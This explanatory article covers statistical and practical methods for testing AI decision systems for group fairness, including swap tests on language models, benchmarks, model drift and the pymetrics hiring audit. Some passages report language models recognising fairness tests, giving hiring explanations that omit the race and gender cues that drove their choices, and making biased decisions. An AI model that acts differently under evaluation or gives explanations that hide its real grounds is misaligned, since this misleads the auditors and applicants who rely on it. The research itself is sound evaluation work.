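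Even a very large test set can contain too few cases of a rare outcome to compare groups reliably. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models of surgical risk from the records of US veterans' hospitals. Their first test set held about 34,000 operations, but only around 2,600 of the patients were women, and probably fewer than 30 of those women died within a month. The model identified a share of deaths that was 9 percentage points higher among women than among men, but the confidence interval ran from −23 to +22.

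A verdict can also flip for reasons unrelated to fairness when the measured gap's margin of error includes the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same trained models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic, and checked whether each gap stayed within a limit of 0.05. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

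### Combined groups

A model can treat each race and each sex acceptably and still disadvantage Black women. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups, and its model approves 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 34 Black women. By race, the approval rates are 50% and 42%, an impact ratio of 0.84. The figures by sex are the same, so the model passes both tests. But the ratio for Black women compared with any other group is 0.68. Researchers call such combined groups intersectional.

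The gap for Black women is significant here, with a z of about 2.3, but with a quarter as many applicants z would be only 1.1. Each further division leaves fewer people from whom to calculate each rate. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. A developer that tested all of them at the usual 5% level could expect about 130 false alarms from a model with no real gaps between groups. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but detecting real gaps would then require larger groups.

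Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated when a group is too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the difference to be significant. If the model refuses 90% of applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, because the chance of that happening at a 90% refusal rate is about 2.5%. An employer using such a model could reject every member of a group of 30 without the test showing a significant difference.

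Ferrara and colleagues' method adapts to the size of the group. It counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the normal approximation, and otherwise it simulates the range of gaps consistent with the data. On the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits, while the adaptive test gave the same answer every time. On census data, the adaptive test found a modest gap in a large group that the fixed limit missed. They also show a case in which the split changed the verdicts of both tests. However, a test can also be consistent because it has too little power to detect a gap.

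*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. With the lender's full file, the gap is 12 points, give or take 7.6, so the score is 4.4 points. With the quarter-size file, the interval includes zero, so the score is 0. The score works well for its main purpose, which is to keep a training method from adjusting to noise in tiny groups. If used as evidence for release, however, it could make a model look fairer than it is when the developer has little data.

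Another approach multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so that small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness tests are meant to protect. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, however badly the model performs for it. The method also discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer collects more records from the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the same model fails.

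They propose asking whether the model works well enough for every group, and offer two ways to handle uncertainty. The optimist passes a model unless the data show that it falls short for some group. The pessimist fails it unless the data show that it is good enough for all of them. If the required accuracy is 65% and the model is right for 70% of a group of 50, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. With 1,000 people in the group, the margin shrinks to 2.4 points and both pass it.

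The optimist's rule can reward a developer for not gathering data, as Himmelreich and colleagues concede, although in their experiments the optimist's score also tended to rise with more data. The pessimist's rule seems the better default before release, at least where the developer can get more records. The developer can deliberately collect extra records from the smallest groups, because with a fixed cut-off a group's share of the test set doesn't distort its selection rate. Where the records don't exist, the honest result to report is "unresolved".

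### Pooling

Combining groups or jobs makes the numbers larger but can hide the gap. An employer uses one vendor's models for two jobs:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are identical, but each job fails the four-fifths rule. With a z-score of about 2.9, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. An applicant from group A who wants job 1 gains nothing from her group's advantage in job 2. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooled figures hid gaps of this kind in real hiring data, and they compare the problem to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

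Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the model for job 1 selects 60% of applicants from each group and the model for job 2 selects 20%. If 160 of group A's 200 applicants and 40 of group B's 200 apply for job 1, and the rest apply for job 2, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%, an impact ratio of 0.54. The gap arises because more of group A applied for the job with the higher selection rate.

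Testing each job separately reduces statistical power. If the true selection rates for a job are 50% for one group and 70% for the other, a test with 15 applicants per group would find a significant gap only about one time in five. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. A vendor with many jobs that each have few applicants has reason to report the pooled figure too, but it can't use that figure to dismiss a gap in a particular job.

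### Distribution shift

A developer tests on people from one place and period and releases the system into another. Researchers call the difference distribution shift. Some measures survive certain shifts by construction. Suppose a recession lowers the share of people who would repay from 75% to 60% in group A and from 45% to 25% in group B. If repayers and defaulters each look the same to the model as before, it still approves 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters:

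s(A) = 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.44

s(B) = 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.30, an impact ratio of 0.68

The ratio has fallen from 0.76 without any change to the model. The share of approved people who repay falls from 90% to 82% in group A and from 71% to 50% in group B, while the error rates stay equal. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that, in general, measures built on error rates stay fixed under this kind of shift, while others can drift. The condition is hard to meet because in a real recession many sound borrowers miss a payment or lose overtime, and so begin to look like defaulters.

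*Retiring Adult* (2021) made experiments on shift easier by supplying prediction tasks from US census data, and it compared results across states and years. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) used one of these tasks, predicting who has public health insurance. It trained every model on Californians and tested it on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. When it compared men and women, three standard fairness methods gave almost the same results as an ordinary model in every state, so they gave little protection. The paper's own method had the best F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, in five states. It did poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people had public insurance.

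Some researchers created the shift artificially. An earlier tool, the Fairness Auditor, generated synthetic datasets in which the training and test data shifted at the same time. It ran methods for correcting unfairness on them and measured how much fairness and usefulness changed. Its creators complained that researchers kept testing such methods on the same few datasets. A developer using synthetic data knows exactly what changed but cannot be sure that the real population will change in the same way.

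The best evidence on change over time comes from Davis and colleagues, who trained models on operations in 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on 1.57 million cases. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Over the decade, the share of women among the patients rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Gaps by race and sex drifted both in the original models and in versions that the researchers recalibrated whenever the predicted risks became unreliable for patients as a whole. The mortality model was recalibrated twice and the readmission model six times.

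Recalibration helped overall performance more than fairness. When the fairness gaps were stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When the gaps were drifting, some updates restored fairness and others made the gaps worse. The evidence concerns hospitals, and some of the quarterly changes will be noise, especially for women. But it is evidence against assuming that a developer can test for fairness once and then maintain only accuracy.

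Any developer with several years of records can run a similar test before release by training on the older years and testing on the newest. A lender can do the same with regions, leaving out one at a time for testing. These tests cover only the changes that appear in the records.

### Test sets from affected parties

In a self-assessment, the developer decides which people to test on. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues at Meta AI (2022) proposed sharing that choice. They wanted every claim of fairness to prompt the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

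Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that activists, journalists, ethics teams or individuals each collect real cases that matter to them and set a pass mark, normally a level of accuracy. An association of self-employed workers, for example, might give a lender the files of members who had repaid loans elsewhere and require the lender's model to approve 80% of them. The developer runs the model on the cases and reports whether it passed, along with the individual predictions. The developer may then call the model fair only with respect to the test sets that the model passed. The researchers deliberately offer no way to combine the results into one score, because they want the parties to argue about the failures.

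The contributors can keep their cases private so that the developer can't train on them. The developer attaches a digital signature, computed from the model, to each prediction to keep it from quietly replacing the model after a complaint. The scheme's designers acknowledge that a developer could create the signing key with one model and make the predictions with another. An independent expert would therefore have to repeat both steps under a confidentiality agreement.

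Outsiders often can't query a bank's model, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues think legislation would help. They also exclude synthetic cases, since a hostile contributor could design some that any model would fail. The Fairness Auditor depends on synthetic data, but its tester has no reason to cheat.

A test set may contain a single case, which makes sense when an error is so offensive that even one is unacceptable. For lending or hiring, small sets again lack statistical power. If the association supplies ten files and the model approves 80% of all such borrowers, it will still approve fewer than eight of the ten about a third of the time. The association may also pick members whom lenders have previously rejected. Their files can reveal a failure that the developer's own data missed, but the lender would need a random sample of self-employed borrowers to learn how common that failure is.

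## Testing language models that make or advise on decisions

The tests so far need records of past applicants and a fixed way of deciding about them, but the developer of a large language model (a system that reads and writes text and can attempt almost any task) has neither. One customer may use the model to shortlist CVs, another to recommend loans and a third to pick benefit claims for inspection. The developer doesn't know which decisions customers will hand over, who the applicants will be, or what the prompt (the text a customer sends to the model) will contain. Without applicants, it can't calculate a selection rate. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore calls for tests under different inputs and design choices instead of setting a target such as selection rates within 80% of each other. The results are meant for someone who knows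 the setting to act on later.

The customer using a model knows the job and the applicants but often can't retrain the model. The developer can test the model on many hypothetical decisions, and the customer can use the same method to test its own prompt.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the tester gives the model two identical cases that differ only in the person's stated or implied group. Social scientists first used the method on people, sending employers fictitious applications under different names. With a language model it works like this:

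1. Write a template with gaps, such as: "The applicant is a [age]-year-old [race] [man/woman] with six years of bookkeeping at a small firm, good references and no experience of our software. Should we offer an interview? Answer yes or no."
2. Fill the gaps with every combination of groups and leave the rest alone. To imply a group without stating it, use a name that is common in that group.
3. Send each version to the model separately, more than once, and record the answers.
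4. Compare the versions of each template, then average over many templates.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and some providers let customers see it. Suppose "yes" gets 0.59 and "no" 0.40 when the applicant is a white man, and 0.66 and 0.33 when he is Black. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, compare such answers by their log odds, and call the difference a discrimination score:

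score = ln(0.66 ÷ 0.33) − ln(0.59 ÷ 0.40) = 0.69 − 0.39 = 0.30

A score of zero means equal treatment. A score of 1 corresponds to a rise from a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Log odds are useful because the gap in percentages can only be small when a model answers "yes" for nearly everyone. A rise from 50% to 53% scores 0.12, while a rise from 95% to 98%, which removes more than half of the refusals, scores 0.95.

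If the tester sees only the answers, it can count the pairs in which they differ. Take 1,000 pairs (invented figures) in which the model invites both versions of the applicant 440 times, only the group A version 60 times, only the group B version 20 times, and neither 480 times:

flip rate = (60 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 8%

gap in selection rates = (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 4 percentage points

z = (60 − 20) ÷ √(60 + 20) ≈ 4.5

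The selection rates are 50% and 46%. With 1,000 different applicants in each group, the same rates would give a z of only 1.8, because differences between the applicants add noise. A swap test removes that noise, so it can detect gaps that an ordinary comparison would miss. This gap would also pass the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.92.

Some flips happen by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *AgentFairBench* therefore repeats identical inputs. It also distinguishes two flip rates, one that compares answers in pairs and one that counts a profile as flipped unless all six race-and-sex versions get the same answer. The second rate rises with the number of versions even if the model ignores race and sex. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of differing from the model's usual one, two versions disagree 9.5% of the time, but six versions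 fail to all agree about 26% of the time.

A swap test measures differences in treatment but shows little about differences in impact. A model that marks down every career break will give the same answer for a man and a woman with the same CV, but it will still reject more women if more women than men have career breaks.

### Anthropic's study of 70 decisions

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2.0, one of the company's own models, which it has long since replaced. They had a language model suggest 96 kinds of decision and write a paragraph-long template for each. They kept 70 templates, removing those that were badly built or in which "yes" was not clearly good for the person. The remaining decisions included job offers, mortgages, parole and backstage passes. The researchers filled in each template with every combination of nine ages, five racial groups and three genders,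 producing 9,450 prompts. Human raters gave the questions an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5.

Compared with a white man of 60, Claude 2.0 was more likely to say "yes" to women, non-binary people and people from each of the other racial groups, and less likely to say it to older people. When names replaced the stated race and gender, the favourable effects became much smaller, and the effect for Black applicants was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also rewrote the questions in other styles. Emotional wording widened the gaps and a formal list of facts narrowed them, but their direction stayed the same. The researchers speculated that the people who rated answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or that the model may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counteract racism and sexism.

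The researchers then added instructions to the prompts. Two worked especially well. One told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other said that the profile contained them only because of a technical quirk and asked for the decision the model would make without them. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15. A score of 0.15 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%. The researchers also compared the new answers with the original ones, because a model could close every gap by giving everyone the same answer, and found a correlation of about 0.92.

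One extra sentence in the prompt may not solve the problem for an employer. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as CVs could change the results, and that a good score was not enough to justify using a model for high-risk decisions.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. The researchers changed the names on 111 real CVs from information technology to signal Black or white, male or female applicants. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. Some prompts also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

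In the simple prompts, the instructions left almost no gap, as in the earlier research. With Meta's company details added, Mistral Small 24B, a model with public weights, invited Black applicants at a rate 11 percentage points higher than white applicants, up from 2 points. The gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading commercial models of the time.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed this gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. For that test the researchers had to use an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, and a swap test can't reveal a gap when almost all the decisions are the same. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but removing those phrases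 left the gaps about as large.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. In one setting where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points, the decision flipped on 63 CVs, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Removing names does not reliably fix the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black colleges over those linked to two mainly white ones. College membership can signal other things, such as prestige, but a correction for race reduced the gap.

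That correction changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about white and about Black applicants and took the difference as a direction, u, along which the model encodes race. They found another for gender in the same way. During use, they shifted each activation v so that its position along that direction was always the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

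v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's original position along the direction. The correction usually brought the gap below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers found the directions using invented cases and applied them successfully to real CVs, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one style of prompt. But it requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't apply it and has to rely on the provider.

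The study covers CVs from one occupation, two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts generally had no detailed job description. Even so, it is strong evidence against approving a model based on short prompts. A customer should run the swap test with the full text it intends to use, including the company description and any quota.

### Newer models and recognisable tests

More recent models may do better. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to two models with public weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, changed only the names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number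 of tests. But the prompts were minimal, so the study doesn't show that newer models would pass with the detail that Karvonen and Marks added.

The researchers checked that their test could detect gaps by planting some of known size. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 in the rankings as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with a margin of error that included zero, so it could have missed small gaps. In the ratings, Black names had a slight advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but it was not statistically significant after the correction.

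Their data also produced a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of hiring cases, scores for applications with Black names appeared to fall by 0.32 points. By accident, the subset had paired those names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the others. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01. A swap test loses its main advantage if the tester analyses only part of the data and doesn't keep the matched pairs together.

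In the rankings, the order of the candidates mattered at least as much as race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race was 0.049 standard deviations, although the study could not show that the difference between the two effects was more than chance. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) found far larger order effects in base models, which have not yet been trained for a particular use. These models changed their top answer in 22% to 63% of cases when only the order of the options changed. A tester who compares two candidates side by side therefore has to run each pair in both orders, or they may mistake an order effect for a preference for a group.

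Models can also easily recognize side-by-side tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model an earlier request and asked for its purpose. When the request was to rank one profile under four names, each from a different racial group, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When they had to pick from a list of purposes, they chose that one every time. They had also ranked all four candidates equally in every case.

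This kind of test does not reveal the models' preferences, whether or not they tied the candidates because they recognised the test. A tie is a sensible answer to four otherwise identical applications. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called that request a fairness test just as often, so the ties are weak evidence that the models were concealing a preference.

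To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing strong and weak profiles, with each racial group appearing equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models now mentioned fairness only 2% of the time when asked an open question about the test's purpose, and there was still no significant gap between groups. An earlier benchmark by Lukk, on charitable aid, had found disparities several times larger under disguise. Vohra and Ravikiran gathered enough data in hiring, but not in lending or medicine, to rule out a penalty as large as the biggest in Lukk's rankings. So one format of the test is useless when models recognize it, but nobody has shown that recognition hid a bias in these five models.

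### FairStress

All of these tests compare final answers. *FairStress*, a benchmark that the US research institute Ai2 released in October 2026, also measures how easily an argument changes the answer. It contains 300 scenarios in 29 domains, including hiring, lending, health care, housing and criminal justice. In each, the model must choose between two people, such as two applicants for a mechanical engineering job or two patients who need the last unit of a scarce medicine.

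In some of the benchmark's scenarios, one candidate clearly fits the stated criteria better, so the test shows whether group membership affects how often the model picks that candidate. In others, the two have different strengths that are hard to compare, so the test shows whom the model favours when neither is clearly better. The prompts also differ in how openly they identify the candidates' groups. Some give no indication, while others use a name associated with a group, hint at the group or state it outright.

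Ai2 then adds what it calls an adversarial prefix, a short argument for one candidate. The argument may claim that a senior leader prefers that person, for example, or appeal to legal risk, supposed evidence or past disadvantage. Each prefix has a matching version that makes the same kind of case for the other candidate. The following invented results show what this adds to a swap test:

| | Stronger candidate from A, weaker from B | Stronger candidate from B, weaker from A |
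|---|---|---|
| Picks the stronger candidate, no added argument | 95% | 95% |
| Switches to the weaker candidate after the argument | 20% | 12% |

An ordinary swap test would find no difference between the groups. But with the argument added, the model abandons a sound choice 8 percentage points more often when the switch benefits group B. This matters in practice because real files contain such arguments, in references or in a manager's note.

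Ai2 tested models from the Olmo, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Claude and GPT families. When the prompts contained no information about groups, the models picked the stronger candidate at nearly the same rate in equivalent versions of a scenario, and split almost evenly when neither was stronger. The order or wording of the scenarios is therefore unlikely to explain the differences that appeared when group information was added. The models' choices became less symmetric as the prompts identified the groups more openly. How likely an argument was to change a decision could depend on which group it favoured. Ai2 also found differences in how models explained their decisions and in their internal activations.

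Combining scenarios, identities and arguments produces more than 13 million test cases, or about 43,000 for each scenario. With so many cases, the results for those scenarios are very precise, but they are less informative for a customer whose decision resembles none of them. Few developers will run all 13 million, so Ai2 also offers a core set of 50,000. It chose these using item response theory, a method from exam design for finding the questions that best distinguish between test-takers.

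FairStress is based on what Ai2 calls symmetric fairness, which means that a model should apply the same criteria to everyone and be equally hard to talk out of a well-supported decision whichever group would benefit. Ai2 acknowledges that this is one conception of fairness among several. An equity-based approach might treat historical discrimination as relevant and favour a minority candidate when other things are equal. The two conceptions conflict most directly over the prefixes about past disadvantage. If a model gives more weight to the claim that a group has been overlooked when the group really has been, this is a bias under the symmetric standard, but someone who favours equity could call it a correct use of history.

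Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* raises a related objection to instructions like those of Tamkin and colleagues. Telling a model to ignore protected characteristics imposes what the article calls "difference unaware" fairness, and it worsened results on a benchmark that tests whether models recognise differences that matter. A model that advises on cervical screening, for instance, has to take sex into account. When a model chooses between job applicants, ignoring protected characteristics seems the better default, because the same qualifications should normally count the same. A developer that applies one instruction to every use of a model will therefore improve some answers and worsen others.

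### Fairness tests in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own test results mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The usual fairness test there is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which appears in nearly every major model report, according to *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026). BBQ describes two people from different groups and asks a question about them. A typical item might mention an older and a younger customer in a phone shop and ask which one struggled with the technology. If the text doesn't reveal the answer, the model should say it can't tell. Other versions reveal the answer, and the model should give it even when it contradicts a stereotype.

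Deng and colleagues showed that a high score on BBQ is weak evidence that a model is fair. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered 79.9% of the questions correctly. It reached 92.9% after training on a single example, and 99.0% when the same example was placed in the prompt instead. The developer's own fully trained version scored 96.1%. They found that the model did not become fairer as its score rose. The example probably teaches the model the format, above all that "can't tell" is an acceptable answer.

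The score can also depend on which interface a customer uses. *When the Top Answer Decides* tested granite-switch, a model that can either write text or return a choice from a list. On BBQ questions about gender that didn't give enough information to pick a person, the model named one anyway 61% of the time through the decision interface, but only 9% of the time through the text interface. A chat test is therefore weak evidence of how the same product will behave when an employer uses it to shortlist applicants, where "can't tell" is also not an option.

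In one recent system card, Anthropic lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. That section has no heading for decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, although Anthropic's researchers published a method for testing such decisions in 2023. An employer or lender therefore lacks the figures a swap test would supply, namely the gap between groups for its kind of decision, along with the prompts used and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

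### Models that change after the test

The results of a customer's own swap test may also stop being valid, because the provider controls the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The test ran three times over 13 months and used 248,400 requests. One model, accessed under the same name a year later, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. When providers had retired a model, its successor had the same bias, but the size and form of that bias differed significantly.

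Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. A lender given no notice could be using a model it has never tested while its files still contain a valid-looking result for the old one. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the test whenever the model changes. If a model's behaviour changes under the same name, the customer can detect the change only by regularly rerunning a fixed set of swap tests.

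## Internal tests compared with results in real use

A fairness test before release predicts how a decision system will treat people it hasn't yet assessed. A developer can check that prediction with a live pilot or by back-testing. In a live pilot, the developer runs the system on real applicants for a limited time and then decides whether to keep it. In back-testing, the developer repeats the fairness test on the people the released system has assessed.

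Outsiders seldom see the results of internal tests or of real use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of real decisions to audit a public employment system, notes that little evidence exists on how such systems behave once public bodies use them. Two cases have enough of a public record to follow from the first test to the last evidence. They are the hiring vendor pymetrics and Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

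### The pymetrics test

In the version outsiders examined in 2020, pymetrics took 64 measurements from each applicant's play in twelve games. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on more than 10,000 players, split equally between groups, and applied the four-fifths rule to five ethnic groups and to the two sexes at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. If no model passed, the company released none, and its analyst could go back to the client to reconsider which employees counted as high performers.

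The company also used the test set while building its models. It searched for a combination of measurements that was both predictive and fair, and it judged fairness during that search on the same players, so a model could pass partly by luck. With 2,000 players in each ethnic group and a cut-off at the 50th percentile, the standard error of an impact ratio near 0.8 is about 0.025, so a model with a true ratio of 0.78 would pass about one time in five.

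### The 2020 cooperative audit

Northeastern University and pymetrics signed an audit contract in March 2020, and the auditors did the work that summer. They agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance or whether the company's back-testing worked.

Pymetrics paid for the audit. To protect their independence, the auditors took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings. They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, and they put the contract and budget online. Four of the eight authors on the resulting paper worked for pymetrics, though Wilson and colleagues state that the company's staff did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

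The auditors read the source code for building models and the records of seven completed client projects, including the full data for one. They kept their planned tests secret from the company. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use sex or ethnicity as an input. The auditors also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks. Some of the safeguards depended on people, since a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second one reviewed the work before release.

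The auditors examined missing data most closely. When players skipped a game or lost their connection, pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players. This could distort the fairness test, because the amount of missing data differed between some ethnic groups, and men and women differed significantly on up to 30 of the 64 measurements. The auditors used several other methods to fill the gaps in the test set and recalculated the ratio for the model the company had chosen. The model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. Models the auditors trained on data filled in other ways were no fairer or more accurate.

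The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the agreed scope, but they could not verify that the test set resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The test set contained only players who had answered an optional survey about their sex and ethnicity. Those players had applied to the company's earlier clients, which the auditors could not identify.

Pymetrics had compared its survey with the records of four clients, covering about 40,000 people, and found no sign that some groups were less willing than others to answer. Its players came from 191 countries, and the auditors accepted that the set was fairly diverse, though not guaranteed to suit every job. Pymetrics said it also repeated the test on real applicants and replaced any model that failed, and the auditors considered this back-testing a reasonable remedy. The audit is therefore good evidence that the company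 ran the test it described, but it shows little about what happened to applicants afterwards.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues studied results from real use, with data on 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On the company's advice, they counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They analysed only applicants who had stated their race.

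| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

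The pooled ratios comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled result and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But the lower rows of the table show gaps in individual positions that don't appear in the pooled figures.

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants drew 39,986 applications from them, or 25.9% of all their applications. That share is much larger than these positions' 10.6% share of all positions because they attracted more Black applicants than most. Nearly a third of Black applicants (30.7%) applied to at least one of them. The 47 positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants drew 115,317 applications from them, or 14.7% of all their applications. If the models at all these positions had recommended each group at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants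 and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Adverse impact on Black applicants was more common in some occupations than others, appearing in 8 of 48 computing and mathematics positions and 2 of 64 sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was rare, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one.

Hundreds of separate tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It works as follows:

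1. For each of the m tests, calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k ÷ m.
4. Treat the results ranked 1 to k as significant and discard the rest.

The correction for testing many positions at once is meant to keep false alarms to an average of about 5% of the significant results. It removed 54 of the 136 positions that had shown adverse impact on Black applicants. The uncorrected figures still matter to an individual employer, because a regulator investigating one position has no reason to correct for the other 771.

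About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, which makes race the weakest part of the data. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not try to infer the missing answers, and they excluded positions with fewer than 30 answers. They expect their results to understate total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people affected, since the study counts nobody at the excluded positions, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on who chose not to answer.

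The study also found an effect that no test of a single model could reveal. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large US companies, and the rate of complete rejection was what independent decisions would produce.

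The vendor does not appear to have publicly answered these findings. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Understanding Your Assessment*, which gives pymetrics' standing position, cites yearly audits under New York City's law, such as BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), as assurance that the company's tools comply with the law.

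### What could explain the gap between test and use

Bommasani and colleagues did not compare each model's result before release with its result in use, so their data don't show how many of the models behind the 82 positions had passed comfortably, barely or by luck. The cause is also unknown. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, co-author Sarah Bana guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons, and Bana noted that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. Bana also suspected that training a model on a client's existing staff carries over the make-up of that workforce, but stressed that the study offers no causal evidence.

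The design of the original test suggests other explanations. The real applicants for a job may have differed from those in the test set, as the auditors had feared. Some models may have passed by chance during the search. The cut-offs may also have differed, because the company tested at percentiles of its test set while the study used a fixed score of 0.5. Finally, 555 models served the 1,746 positions, so the same model could pass with one pool of applicants and fail with another.

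Back-testing should have caught such failures whatever their cause. Neither the audit nor the later study reports how many models pymetrics withdrew after a back-test, or whether it ran these tests separately for each position. Even separate tests would have missed many such failures. An average position in the data had roughly 90 applicants who said they were Black and 340 who said they were white. If the true selection rates were 46.4% and 58%, an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, a test on that many applicants would find a statistically significant gap only about half the time. A yearly back-test would include even fewer people.

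### Amsterdam's first model

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to do this first screening. The city wanted to open fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them. The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The inputs did not include sex, nationality or age.

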